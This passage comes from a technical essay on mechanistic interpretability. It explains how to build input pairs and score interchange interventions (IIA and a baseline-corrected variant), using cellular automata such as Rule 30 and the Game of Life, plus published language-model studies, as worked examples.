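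In a second experiment, Gray tests whether an answer stays the same when it should, although he edits inputs rather than activations. His model receives numbers linked by two unknown operators, such as XOR and OR, and has to identify both. When he substituted numbers that implied a different operator, the model identified the new one 77–100% of the time. When he changed only the numbers that determine the first operator, its answer for the second stayed the same in 94–100% of cases. This is good evidence about which inputs the model uses for each answer, but it doesn't locate either operator inside the network.

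### Effects on neighbouring outputs

Because neighbouring windows overlap, a one-cell difference can affect up to three outputs, and it is worth recording all of them.

For example, the base row 1010100 and the source row 1010000 differ only at cell 5, which is R in cell 4's window.

| | output at cell 3 | cell 4 | cell 5 | cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base, ordinary run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| source, ordinary run | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
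| base, with m swapped for cell 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| base, with m swapped for cell 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| base, with a unit carrying the value of cell 5 swapped for all windows | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row and the last show the same flip at cell 4, so the outputs at other cells are needed to distinguish a unit carrying m for cell 4 from one carrying the raw value of cell 5. The most reliable place to look is immediately to the right of the differing cell, here at cell 6, because the differing cell is the L of that window and flipping L always changes the output. At cell 5, the effect would have disappeared if cell 6 had been 1.

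### Varying the context and covering every row

The cells outside the window should be the same in base and source, so that they can't contribute to the effect. They should still vary from one pair to the next. One of the rules in Gray's experiments, which he calls Rule D, shows why. Write L1 and R1 for the nearest neighbours and L2 and R2 for the next ones out:

next value = L1 XOR ((C OR R1) AND (L2 OR R2))

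Rule D gives the same output as Rule 30 whenever L2 or R2 is 1. Suppose an experimenter mistakes a network trained on Rule D for a Rule 30 network and happens to keep L2 at 1 in every input. All 64 pairs could then match Rule 30's predictions, and even flipping R2, which is just outside the supposed window, would have no effect. The error is only detectable when L2 and R2 are both 0.

In random rows with equally many 0s and 1s, that happens a quarter of the time. The chance of missing it in 20 random contexts is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. If a failure occurs in only 1% of contexts, the chance of missing it is still about 5% with 300 contexts. Trying every context is infeasible for a row of 101 cells, the width that Gray used, so the number of contexts tested limits which failures the test can detect.

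It is better to list the 24 one-cell pairs, run each in the same number of contexts and report the results separately than to rely on randomly chosen windows, because a failure on one row is then visible however rare the row is in the data. If only one cell in ten is 1, the window 000 accounts for about 73% of random windows and 111 for 0.1%, so a network could treat 111 differently from all the other rows with hardly any effect on its score. The share of pairs for which the output is predicted to change also depends on how common 1s are. If nine cells in ten are 1, R is usually 1, so a change is predicted for only 10% of C-only pairs.

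### How researchers build minimal pairs

For a local rule, the experimenter can make a pair by flipping one bit. It is harder to find two text inputs that differ in only one relevant respect. *PatchLens* pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which studies models that read both text and images, keeps the image fixed and changes one word, as in "Should I stop?" and "Should I go?", then swaps activations in both directions. Because models divide words into tokens differently, the researchers check separately for each model whether a pair is suitable for a swap at a single token. Cellular automata don't have this problem because the cells in a row always line up.

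Apart from the changed cell, the two inputs also need to match in format. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looks for features behind a behaviour by contrasting two sets of prompts, and one experiment varied only the contrast set. The prompts for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, were multiple-choice questions. When the contrast set was ordinary web or encyclopedia text, the method found nothing useful because it couldn't separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format. The method is not an interchange intervention, but a source input in a different format would cause the same problem in one.

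Researchers also filter pairs by how the model performs. Mueller and colleagues drop an example when the model gets either the base or any of its counterfactual inputs wrong. *Failure by Interference* (2025), on how language models balance parentheses, keeps an altered prompt only if the model prefers that prompt's answer. Filtering helps because a failed swap is hard to interpret if the network was wrong before the swap. For Rule 30, however, if a network always errs on 111, the filter would remove every pair containing that window, so the experimenter should say which rows it removed.

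*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", with the same answer options in both prompts, and selects swaps so that changed and unchanged outcomes are about equally common. That is reasonable for training data, but balancing by observed outcome would spoil a test of Rule 30, because the results would determine which swaps count as evidence. The experimenter should balance by the predicted outcome, which is known before the network runs.

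### The source input defines the test

Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent". Their example is a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store, John gives an apple to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". If the source replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it completes the sentence in general. Similarly, what a Rule 30 pair tests depends on which cell differs. L-only pairs test whether the unit is unaffected by L, C-only pairs test whether it responds to C, and neither kind tests both.

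The choice of what differs between the two inputs can have a large effect on the measured result. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied how language models answer multiple-choice questions. In some pairs they moved the letter of the correct option, and in others its content. They then copied the full activation vector at the line break after an option into the place of the option with the same letter, and measured how much of the original answer's score came back, with 1 meaning all of it. For Llama-3.2-3B the result was 0.94 when the letter had moved and 0.18 when the content had moved. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.72 when the letter had moved and 0.91 when the content had moved. Reporting only one of these numbers would be misleading for either model.

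The choice doesn't always matter so much. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) describes a search for the parts of a protein model that detect repeated sequences, in which several ways of altering the input all led to a shared core mechanism. The main difference was that one way ranked the relevant parts better, so fewer of them were needed to account for the same share of the model's performance. Such agreement is reasonable to expect when the alterations all disturb the same variable, but L-only and C-only pairs disturb different ones.

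For this reason the benchmark assigns each base a fixed set of counterfactual inputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that kept these assignments for the training, validation and test examples. Entrants could train on the public pairs, and the organisers scored them on private ones. In one part of the competition, entrants had to find units that carry a given variable.

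The portion about cities shows that well-chosen pairs can reveal when a swap isn't selective enough. The variables are a city's country, continent and language. Half of the base prompts ask about the variable that the experimenter swaps. The other half ask about a different one, so the swap should leave the answer unchanged, as with an L-only pair. Copying the entire activation vector agreed with the causal model on only 45–53% of swaps, averaged over layers, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the requirement that other attributes stay the same. On multiple-choice questions where the variable was the answer itself, copying the entire vector reached 99–100% at its best layer.

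Fixed pairs also make later improvements easier to interpret. For Llama-3.1, the strongest original method averaged 58–75% on the three city variables, and the one team that entered this part of the competition raised the range to 70–84%. If the methods had been tested on different pairs, the gain could have come from easier pairs.

Even a fixed dataset needs a record of what each pair predicts. Mueller and colleagues describe half of their addition pairs as leaving the carry unchanged, and give 17 + 75 and 11 + 71 as an example. But the carry differs in that example, because 7 + 5 carries a 1 and 1 + 1 does not. They also say that the pairs in this half always require a change in the output. For a local rule, the causal model can automatically record the two windows, the surrounding cells, m in each input and the predicted output at every cell. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends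 testing on families of prompts that were not used in the search for a unit. A test of Rule 30 needs all eight windows, so none can be held back, but the experimenter can reserve some of the surrounding contexts until the choice of unit is final.

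## Pairs of inputs chosen by the predicted intermediate value

An experimenter can choose pairs by the value of m in each window and let the cells differ in any way, so that the pairs include some in which C and R change together. Choosing pairs this way requires only the causal model. In Rule 30, m is 0 for the windows 000 and 100 and 1 for the other six.

### Equal m, different m and crossed pairs

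Three sources for the same base, 010, show what can happen.

| source | ordinary outputs of base and source | m in base and source | predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

With 010 as the base and 001 as the source, m is 1 in both windows, due to C in the base and R in the source. The swap should change nothing if the unit carries m. If the unit carried only C, the swap would set C to 0 while the base's R is also 0, and the output would fall to 0. Exchanging the base and source would not reveal this, because the new base's R is 1 and keeps the OR at 1.

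With 000 as the source, m differs and L is the same. The output should change to 0, which is also the source's ordinary output.

With 100 as the source, both m and L differ from their values in the base. Flipping both inputs of an XOR doesn't change its result, so the two windows have the same ordinary output. The swap changes only m, so it should flip the output. We can call a pair crossed if its predicted output matches neither the base's ordinary output nor the source's. The 001/100 pair in the earlier worked example is also crossed.

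Of the 64 ordered pairs of windows, 24 have different values of m, since one window must come from the two with m = 0, the other must come from the six with m = 1, and either can be the base (2 × 6 × 2 = 24). These are the informative pairs, for which the hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the base output. L is the same in 12 of them and different in the other 12, which are the crossed pairs. Of the remaining 40 pairs, 24 have equal m but differ in C, R or both, 8 differ only in L, and 8 have the same window twice.

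### Why crossed pairs are the most demanding

If the network ignores a unit, the swap leaves the base's output unchanged. If the unit holds the finished answer, the swap changes the output to the source's. In a crossed pair, the base and source have the same output and the predicted output is the other value, so neither case would produce the prediction. The table below gives the number of pairs on which each possible content of the unit would lead to the output predicted for m, assuming that the rest of the network combines the swapped value correctly with the base's other values.

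| the unit carries | equal m (40 pairs) | different m, same L (12 pairs) | crossed (12 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C OR R | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| nothing that the network uses | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| the finished output | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| C alone | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| C XOR R | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| L alone | 20 | 0 | 12 |

As the last row shows, a unit carrying L also passes every crossed pair, because L differs in all of them and changing L flips the output just as changing m would. With only two possible outputs, any flip gives the right result. The pairs with different m and the same L rule out the possibility that the unit carries L, so an experimenter needs both kinds of pair.

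Crossed pairs give stronger evidence when there are more possible outputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses sums of three numbers, with the sum of the first two as the intermediate value. If the base is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and the source is 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, the swap should give 9 + 3 = 12, which a network is unlikely to produce by accident.

Yes/no tasks have the same weakness as binary cells. In an example from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, the model decides whether an amount lies within a price range. The correct answer is "no" for both the base input, where $1.50 is below a range of $2.50 to $7.50, and the source input, where $9.50 is above a range of $3.50 to $8.50. But if a unit encodes whether the amount exceeds the lower limit, copying its value from the source into the base should change the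 base's answer to "yes", because $1.50 is below the base's upper limit.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used a crossed pair to separate an intermediate value from a finished answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. In one example, the base answer is coffee and the source answer is tea. They copied the activation vector at the last position of the input from one run to the other, one layer at a time. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying it after layer 56 gave the source's drink in all 80 pairs. Copying it anywhere from layer 34 to layer 52 consistently gave the other drink in the base story (beer in the example), which neither run normally gives.

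The paper's explanation is that the earlier layers hold a pointer to the drink's place in the story, first or second, and that the model looks up the drink itself between layers 52 and 56. The source's pointer refers to the first drink, which is beer in the base story, so swapping it in should produce beer. The paper calls the result strong evidence, and the result does rule out that the earlier layers already contain the word "tea". But each story has only two drinks, so a disturbance that made the model choose the wrong one would also produce beer. A useful control would be a source whose pointer refers to the same place as the base's, since swapping it in should leave the answer at coffee.

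Longer outputs avoid most of this difficulty. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) constructs each pair from the intended output. It starts with a random sequence such as b d a c and selects each position with probability one half. Replacing the selected positions with random symbols gives the base, and replacing the others gives the source. If the first and third positions are selected, the base might be X d Y c and the source b 4 a 1. Copying whatever represents those two positions from the source run into the base run should make the network output b d a c, which was not the input in either run. A general disturbance would hardly ever restore both missing symbols and leave the other two unchanged.

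*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) keeps only pairs that predict a change, so that the effect of a swap is visible in the output. For Rule 30, this would mean keeping the 24 informative pairs and dropping the other 40. A unit that has no effect on the output would then fail every time, which is an advantage. But a network whose output flipped whenever a swap disturbed it at all would pass every time, and only the pairs with equal m could reveal the problem.

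### Pairs on which rival hypotheses disagree

Once the rival hypotheses are written down, the experimenter works out what each one predicts for each of the 64 pairs and sets aside the pairs for which all the predictions are the same. For the six possibilities in the previous table, there are 14 such pairs. Eight have the same window twice, and the other six include base 001 with source 010. These 14 pairs can't distinguish between the six possibilities, but they are still worth running as checks on the network.

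One pair with a binary output can only divide the rivals into two groups. Three pairs can produce eight patterns of results, and for Rule 30, three well-chosen pairs are enough to separate all six rivals. Each base input below normally gives an output of 1.

| the unit carries | base 011, source 100 | base 010, source 101 | base 010, source 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C OR R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
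| C XOR R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the finished output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nothing that the network uses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first pair rules out most of the other values the unit might carry. It is a crossed pair whose base has C and R both equal to 1, and the output after the interchange is 0 only if the unit carries m or L. If the interchange changes only C, R keeps the OR at 1, and if it changes only C XOR R, the base's C AND R keeps the OR at 1.

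The output patterns 001 and 010 don't appear in the table, so observing either would show that none of the six hypotheses is right. But a hypothesis that nobody listed can predict the same outputs as a listed one. For example, a unit carrying R alone would give 1, 1, 1, the same as an ignored unit. Adding the pair with base 001 and source 010 distinguishes these two, because the output then falls to 0 only if the unit carries R.

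When there are more possible outputs, a single pair of inputs can distinguish several rival hypotheses at once. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models retrieve a fact from a list. In their example's base input, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The base answer is tea and the source answer is pie.

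The researchers then copied the activation vector at the last position of the source into the base. The answer should become jam if the vector carries the position of the relevant statement, which is second in the source, ale if it carries the name Ann, and pie if it carries a direct pointer to the word "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer stays tea.

Earlier studies had mostly supported the first explanation, with the clearest support coming from lists of two or three statements. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of 20 statements. In the model gemma-2-2b-it, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the name and the pointer mattered more. A causal model that combined all three mechanisms predicted the distribution of next words with 95% agreement. The earlier hypothesis was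 therefore incomplete, and showing this required longer lists and pairs of inputs for which the mechanisms predicted different answers.

In the pairs used by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, "pie" is both what a pointer would retrieve and the source's ordinary answer, so these swaps can't distinguish a pointer from a finished answer. They recognise this and use a separate experiment to decide between the two. The informative Rule 30 pairs in which L is the same have the same problem.

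Another approach is to make a separate set of pairs for each hypothesis, as *Interpretability at Scale* does for its causal models. This measures how well each hypothesis predicts the results of its own swaps. But if two hypotheses make the same predictions for most of those pairs, both will do well, and the comparison will give little evidence about which is right. A common set of pairs for which their predictions differ is a more direct test.

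Careful pairing seems to matter less when the pairs are used to train a method that searches for units. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports an experiment that kept the same base inputs and amount of training but shuffled which source went with which base. Accuracy fell from 91.40% to 90.06% when the training target was the correct answer for each pair, and by only 0.07 percentage points with another training target. This is plausible because many random pairs are informative, including 24 of 64 (38%) in Rule 30. Choosing test pairs at random is still risky, because the remaining rivals may disagree on only a few pairs.

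If the experimenter has no list of rivals, the 64 swaps can suggest some. We group source windows together when they lead to the same output on every base. For a unit carrying m, 000 and 100 form one group and the other six windows form another. For a unit carrying C alone, there are two groups of four, one for each value of C. For a unit carrying C XOR R, there are also two groups of four, one where C and R are equal and one where they differ. The groups show which differences in the unit affect the output, and the experimenter can look for what the windows in each group have in common.

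### Values that no swap can separate

These groups can be coarser than what the unit stores, because a swap separates two values only if they lead to different outputs on some base input. The rule limits when this can happen.

Suppose a unit depends on only some of the cells in the window. The values of those cells form a partial window, and a completion is a choice of values for the remaining cells. To follow the rule perfectly, a network needs to distinguish two partial windows only if some completion gives them different outputs.

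In Rule 30, if the partial window is C and R, the missing cell is L. The values 01, 10 and 11 all give 1 when L is 0 and 0 when L is 1, while 00 gives the opposite. These two classes correspond to the two values of m. If the partial window is L and C instead, each of the four combinations gives a different pair of outputs for R = 0 and R = 1, so a network that combined L and C first would have to keep the values of both cells.

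Rule 110, another of the 256 rules for a row of binary cells, is between these cases. Its outputs for each combination of L and C are:

| L C | output if R = 0 | output if R = 1 | effect on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | copy |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | copy |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | ignore, output 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | flip |

L makes no difference when C is 0, so the values of L and C fall into three classes: 00 and 10 together, 01 alone, and 11 alone. A unit that stored both cells would therefore give the same result in every swap as one that stored only the class.

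The three classes can be distinguished only if the bases include both values of R. Swapping 01 for 11 has no effect when R is 0, and swapping 01 for 00 has no effect when R is 1. An experimenter who used only one value of R could therefore wrongly conclude that the network needs just two classes.

The limit is particularly important in the Game of Life. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. In all other cases the next value is dead. The neighbour count ranges from 0 to 8, but only three classes matter for the next step:

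| live neighbours | next value if the cell is dead | next value if the cell is live |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | dead | live |
| 3 | live | live |
| any other number | dead | dead |

Suppose a network trained on the Game of Life counts the live neighbours, and one unit holds the exact count. Replacing a count of 5 with 7 should not change the output, but it should not change the output if the unit only records "neither 2 nor 3" either. The two hypotheses predict the same outputs for all 262,144 pairs, so comparing outputs after swaps in a one-step network can't show that the network stores the exact count. A probe might find the exact count in the unit, but it wouldn't show that the network uses it. The unrounded output might also change slightly, say from 0.02 to 0.04, but the rule determines only the rounded output.

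Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* defines an operation called value merge, which replaces several values of a variable with one. It connects this operation with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it did so because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, it would be misleading to say that a cell died because it had exactly five live neighbours, when four or six would have had the same effect.

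The exact count matters more before the network has counted all the neighbours. Suppose a unit holds the number of live cells among the first six neighbours, and the network has yet to add the other two and the centre. Counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are all different, because the outcome depends on the remaining cells in a different way for each. Only counts of 4 or more are equivalent, since the cell will be dead whatever the remaining cells are. When only one neighbour remains, a count of 0 is also equivalent to these, because the total can no longer reach 2. Swapping partial counts can therefore provide better evidence that a network adds up neighbours than swapping the final count, if the network has units that hold them.

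The Game of Life also shows that crossed pairs can be rare. One example has a live base cell with five live neighbours and a dead source cell with two. Both normally give a dead cell, but after the swap the base is a live cell with two live neighbours, which should survive. The other possibility is a dead base cell with three live neighbours and a live source cell with two. Both normally give a live cell, but the swap should give a dead one. Only a source count of 2 can produce a crossed pair, because the output for any other count doesn't depend on the centre cell.

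Of the 256 arrangements of eight neighbours, 28 have two live cells, 56 have three and 172 have some other number. This gives 172 × 28 + 56 × 28 = 6,384 crossed pairs, or 2.4% of the total. The hypothesis predicts a change for about 39% of pairs, and only about one in 16 of these informative pairs is crossed, compared with half in Rule 30, so it helps to select crossed pairs deliberately.

### Following the rule for several steps

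In the cases so far, the output has come directly after the intermediate value. If a network computes several steps of a rule internally, an experimenter can also swap the predicted next state of a cell and check whether the following step applies the rule to the new value.

Suppose the base row has a single 1 at cell 5 and the source row is all 0s. Under Rule 30, the source stays all 0s. After the first step, the experimenter sets the unit for cell 5 to its value from the source, which changes that cell from 1 to 0. The table gives the values that Rule 30 then predicts for cells 2 to 8.

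| | after step 1 | after step 2 | after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| base, ordinary run | 0011100 | 0110010 | 1101111 |
| base, with cell 5 swapped after step 1 | 0010100 | 0110110 | 1100101 |

After step 2, only cell 6 has changed. Its value is 1 but was 0 in both ordinary runs, so this is a crossed prediction. After step 3, cells 5 and 7 have changed.

In Rule 30, each cell's next value depends only on the cell itself and its two immediate neighbours, so the effect of an altered value can spread by at most one cell on each side per step. Here the effect must stay within cells 4 to 6 after step 2 and within cells 3 to 7 after step 3. A change at cell 8 after step 3 would be a clear failure. It could mean that the unit carries information about more than one cell, or that the network is not computing the row step by step.

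Under the rule, the right edge of the effect must move exactly one cell per step, to cell 6 and then to cell 7, because the altered cell is the L of its right-hand neighbour's window and changing L always changes the output. On the left, the effect can disappear. Cell 4 doesn't change after step 2 because its own value is already 1, which makes C OR R equal to 1 regardless of cell 5.

This experiment can detect a shortcut even when the network's outputs are correct. A cell's value after two steps of Rule 30 depends on five cells, so a network could learn a 32-entry table and predict the row two steps ahead without computing the row in between. No choice of unit would then give the predicted results. The experiment adds little for a network that outputs one step, rounds each cell to 0 or 1 and takes that row as its next input. Overwriting an output of such a network is the same as giving it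 a different input, so the result only tests its ordinary accuracy again.

A more elaborate test checks whether one step can use a value that a swap altered in the previous step. Geiger and colleagues define recursive interchange interventions, in which the source run itself contains a swap. For Rule 30, the experimenter could change m during the first step of the source run, let the network compute the new cell value, and copy the activation for that value into the base run before the second step. If the second step treats the copied value like any other 0 or 1, the first step still produces the value in its usual form after an intervention.

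Running more steps doesn't help show whether the Game of Life network stores the exact neighbour count. That count affects later steps only through the cell's next value, which is the same for counts of 5 and 7. The state of a finite-state machine, however, can have effects that appear only later. For example, a machine that reports whether the number of 1s so far is a multiple of four has four states, for remainders of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and answers "no" in the last three. If the base is in state 2 and the experimenter swaps in state 1, the answer stays the same. But if the next two symbols are both 1, the base would normally reach state 0 and answer "yes", while after the swap it should reach state 3 and answer "no". For a machine, the completions include every possible sequence of later symbols.

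Crossed pairs are also less important in a recurrent network. Giving the source a different suffix from the base would turn some of He and colleagues' parity pairs into crossed pairs, but it wouldn't change the experiment, because the network hasn't processed the suffix when the swap happens. Crossed pairs matter most for networks that receive the whole window at once and could have computed the answer before the swap.

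### An experiment on three-valued logic

In *THEIA*, Li (2026) tested a network on Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, whose values are true, false and unknown. A OR B is true if either is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown. A AND B is false if either is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown. Each operator's truth table has nine rows.

The network has four modules. The first does arithmetic on two numbers and outputs a result, c. The second compares c with another number, d, and the third checks whether c belongs to a given set. The fourth combines these two results using a logical operator. Any of the inputs may be unknown. The unit in the experiment was the comparison module's whole activation vector, and the hypothesis was that the final module depends on this vector when computing whether the answer is unknown.

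For OR, Li built 1,000 pairs for one trained network. The two inputs in a pair had the same numbers, arithmetic operation and set, and c was never in the set, so the set check was always false. Li chose d so that the comparison was true in the base, and marked d as unknown in the source. The correct answer was therefore true for the base (true OR false) and unknown for the source (unknown OR false). Li also checked that the vector from the set module was byte-for-byte identical in the two runs.

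The network answered all 1,000 base inputs correctly but only 986 of the source inputs, and Li kept the 986 pairs in which both answers were right. Replacing the base's comparison vector with the source's changed the answer from true to unknown in all 986 pairs. Across five networks trained from different random starting points, the same change occurred in all 4,898 eligible pairs. In a similar experiment with AND, in which the set check was always true, the answer changed in all 4,719 pairs.

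The way the pairs were built made these high numbers almost certain. In the network's equations, the final module receives only the comparison vector, the set vector and the operator, and the last two were the same in both runs. Replacing the comparison vector gave the final module exactly the inputs it had received in the source run, so it had to give the source's answer, which the filter had already ensured was "unknown". The swap could have failed only if information about d had reached the final module by another route, and the equations contain no such route. Li describes the experiment as tightly controlled by construction and seems right to treat the result as a precondition for interpreting other findings, not as independent proof.

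The pairs also cover little of the logic. The comparison has three possible values, so it can change in six ways, but the experiment tested only the change from true to unknown. Li deliberately excluded cases such as "true OR unknown", where one true value settles the answer. Swapping the other value in these cases should have no effect whether or not the network has a hidden shortcut, so they can't answer Li's question. They would still be worth including to test the rule itself, because a comparison vector that made the answer unknown in every case would fail on them.

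A crossed pair would be a harder test. For AND, suppose both values are true in the base, so the answer is true. In the source, the comparison is unknown and the set check is false, so the answer is false. Replacing only the base's comparison with the source's should then give "unknown AND true", which is unknown. Neither run gives that answer without the replacement, and the final module would have to combine vectors from different inputs to produce it.

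## Scoring partial agreement

A trained network will usually match the causal model on some pairs and not on others. The standard summary is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the output that the causal model predicts. If there are N possible inputs and the experimenter tests every ordered pair of a base b and a source s, then

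IIA = (1/N²) × Σ 1[network(b, s) = model(b, s)]

The sum runs over all N² pairs. network(b, s) is the network's output after the swap, translated into a cell value, and model(b, s) is the prediction. The bracket is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. For Rule 30, N is 8 and the prediction is L(b) XOR m(s). Geiger and colleagues use this formula in *Inducing Causal Structure*. They say that perfect scores are rare in complex networks and that researchers often estimate IIA from a random sample of pairs.

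Their network for A AND B, described earlier, answers all four inputs correctly but fails six of its 32 swaps, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. This is only slightly better than the 75% it would score if the swaps did nothing. Only eight swaps should change the base's answer, so two units with no effect on the output would still agree with the causal model on the other 24. The causal model predicts "true" for eight swaps (not the same eight) and "false" for the rest. The network gets all 24 "false" predictions right but only two of the "true" ones, both with the same input as base and source.

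### Raw and corrected scores for Rule 30

With Rule 30 and all 64 pairs, the score of each rival can be worked out exactly.

If the network ignores the unit, every swap leaves the base's output unchanged. That output is right for the 40 pairs with equal m and wrong for the 24 informative pairs, so the IIA is 40/64, or 62.5%.

Suppose instead that the unit carries only C, and that later layers combine it with the base's own R. After the swap, the output is L(b) XOR (C(s) OR R(b)), where the rule requires L(b) XOR (C(s) OR R(s)). These agree in all 32 of the 64 pairs where C(s) is 1. When C(s) is 0, they agree only if base and source have the same R, as they do in another 16 pairs. The IIA is therefore 48/64, or 75%.

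A unit that carries the whole window, like the middle layer of the lookup network, agrees only on the 32 pairs with the same L, so its IIA is 50%.

On the 24 informative pairs alone, the ignored unit scores 0 and the C-only unit scores 12/24. In 12 of these pairs, m should rise from 0 to 1. The base's C and R are both 0, so the output changes only if the source's C is 1, which is true of four of the six possible sources. That gives the C-only unit 8 successes. In the other 12 pairs, m should fall from 1 to 0. The swap sets C to 0, but the OR stays at 1 unless the base's R is also 0, which is true of two of the six possible bases. That gives 4 more successes. The whole-window unit also scores 12/24, because the base and source have the same L in half of the pairs.

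A simple correction puts the ignored unit at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. If a is the IIA and a0 is the score of a unit with no effect on the same pairs, then

corrected score = (a − a0) / (1 − a0)

The C-only unit's score is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 1/3. The score also equals the number of informative pairs that pass minus the number of other pairs that fail, all divided by the number of informative pairs. The C-only unit passes 12 of the 24 informative pairs and fails 4 of the others, which again gives (12 − 4)/24 = 1/3. The network for A AND B gets (4 − 2)/8 = 1/4.

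Arad and colleagues use a correction of the same form in another part of their competition, where entrants had to find the subset of a network's components responsible for a behaviour. They subtract the result for an empty subset from the result for the entrant's subset, then divide by the difference between the results for the full network and the empty subset.

The table gives the scores for all the rivals considered so far, including a unit that is one of two copies of m, where the next layer takes the OR of both.

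| the unit carries | all 64 pairs | corrected score | informative pairs (24) | m should rise (12) | m should fall (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C OR R | 64 | 1 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| one of two copies of C OR R | 52 | 1/2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| C alone | 48 | 1/3 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| C XOR R | 48 | 1/3 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| nothing that the network uses | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the whole window, or the finished output | 32 | −1/3 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
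| L alone | 32 | −1/3 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

A negative score means that the swap produced agreement on fewer pairs than no swap would have. An important unit can still have a negative score. For example, a unit holding the finished output gets −1/3. A network that gave a random output after every swap would also average −1/3, because it would agree on about 32 of the 64 pairs.

The score on informative pairs alone is a useful second figure but a poor replacement. Random outputs would average 12/24, the same score as four rows in the table. The network from the previous section whose output flips at any disturbance would score 24/24. If its unit took a different value on each of the eight windows, it would fail the 32 pairs that have equal m but different windows, so its corrected score would be (24 − 32)/24, or −1/3.

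The value of a0 depends on the set of pairs and is not fixed by the rule. If nine cells in ten are 1 and the experimenter draws windows at random, m is 0 in only 1% of them. Base and source then differ in m about 2% of the time, so a unit with no effect has an IIA of 98%. Without the baseline, a reader cannot distinguish this score from near-perfect agreement.

### Reading the failures

The C-only unit and the C XOR R unit have the same IIA and corrected score, but they fail on different pairs. The next table sorts the pairs by the values of C and R. Each entry covers four pairs, one for each combination of L in the base and L in the source, and these four either all succeed or all fail.

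| C R of base | source 00 | source 01 | source 10 | source 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | both agree | C-only fails | both agree | XOR fails |
| 01 | C-only fails | both agree | both agree | XOR fails |
| 10 | both agree | C-only fails | both agree | XOR fails |
| 11 | both fail | both agree | both agree | both agree |

All 16 failures of the C-only unit occur when the source's C is 0 and the two inputs have different values of R. When C is 0, m equals R. When the source's C is 1, m is 1 regardless of R, and the unit passes all 32 pairs. From this pattern, an experimenter could infer that the unit carries C but not R. For the C XOR R unit, 12 of the 16 failures have a source in which C and R are both 1, the only combination for which XOR and OR give different results.

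The duplicate fails only on pairs where m should decrease, so grouping the pairs by direction of change identifies it. The whole-window unit and the L-only unit each pass half the pairs in each direction, so this grouping doesn't distinguish them. Only the L-only unit passes the crossed pairs, so those pairs tell the two apart.

So a report on Rule 30 should break down its results at least by kind of pair, by the row of the table in base and source, and by whether m should rise or fall. All three breakdowns can come from a single grid of 64 results, which I think the report should also print.

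When there are more than two possible outputs, wrong answers can help explain why an intervention failed. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies a language model that has to give the largest number in a list, and sorts its answers after each intervention into categories, including one for answers that join the first digit of one candidate to the last digit of another. In one example, the original numbers were 99 and 61, and the altered numbers were 12 and 61. After the researchers copied part of the original run's state into the altered run at the position of the first number, the model answered 12, which was neither the original answer, 99, nor the altered one, 61. An exact-match score would count both 12 and an unchanged 61 as failures, though they suggest different explanations.

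Scores for language models usually need to be broken down by layer as well. Arad and colleagues report both the average over layers and the best layer. For the carry digit in addition, the best method for Llama-3.1 averaged 54% and reached 65% at its best layer. On a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2, one method averaged 57% for the variable that holds the answer and reached 96% at its best layer. The average is hard to interpret here because it includes layers where the variable isn't expected to be. To correct any of these figures for the score that a unit with no effect would get, a reader would also need to know how often the base input's own answer matched the predicted one.

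### What exact matching hides

Unlike IIA, which uses the rounded output, a graded score uses the numbers before rounding. Networks that choose between answers usually compute a raw score for each one, called its logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities. For a binary cell, the logit for 1 minus the logit for 0 equals the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to 1.

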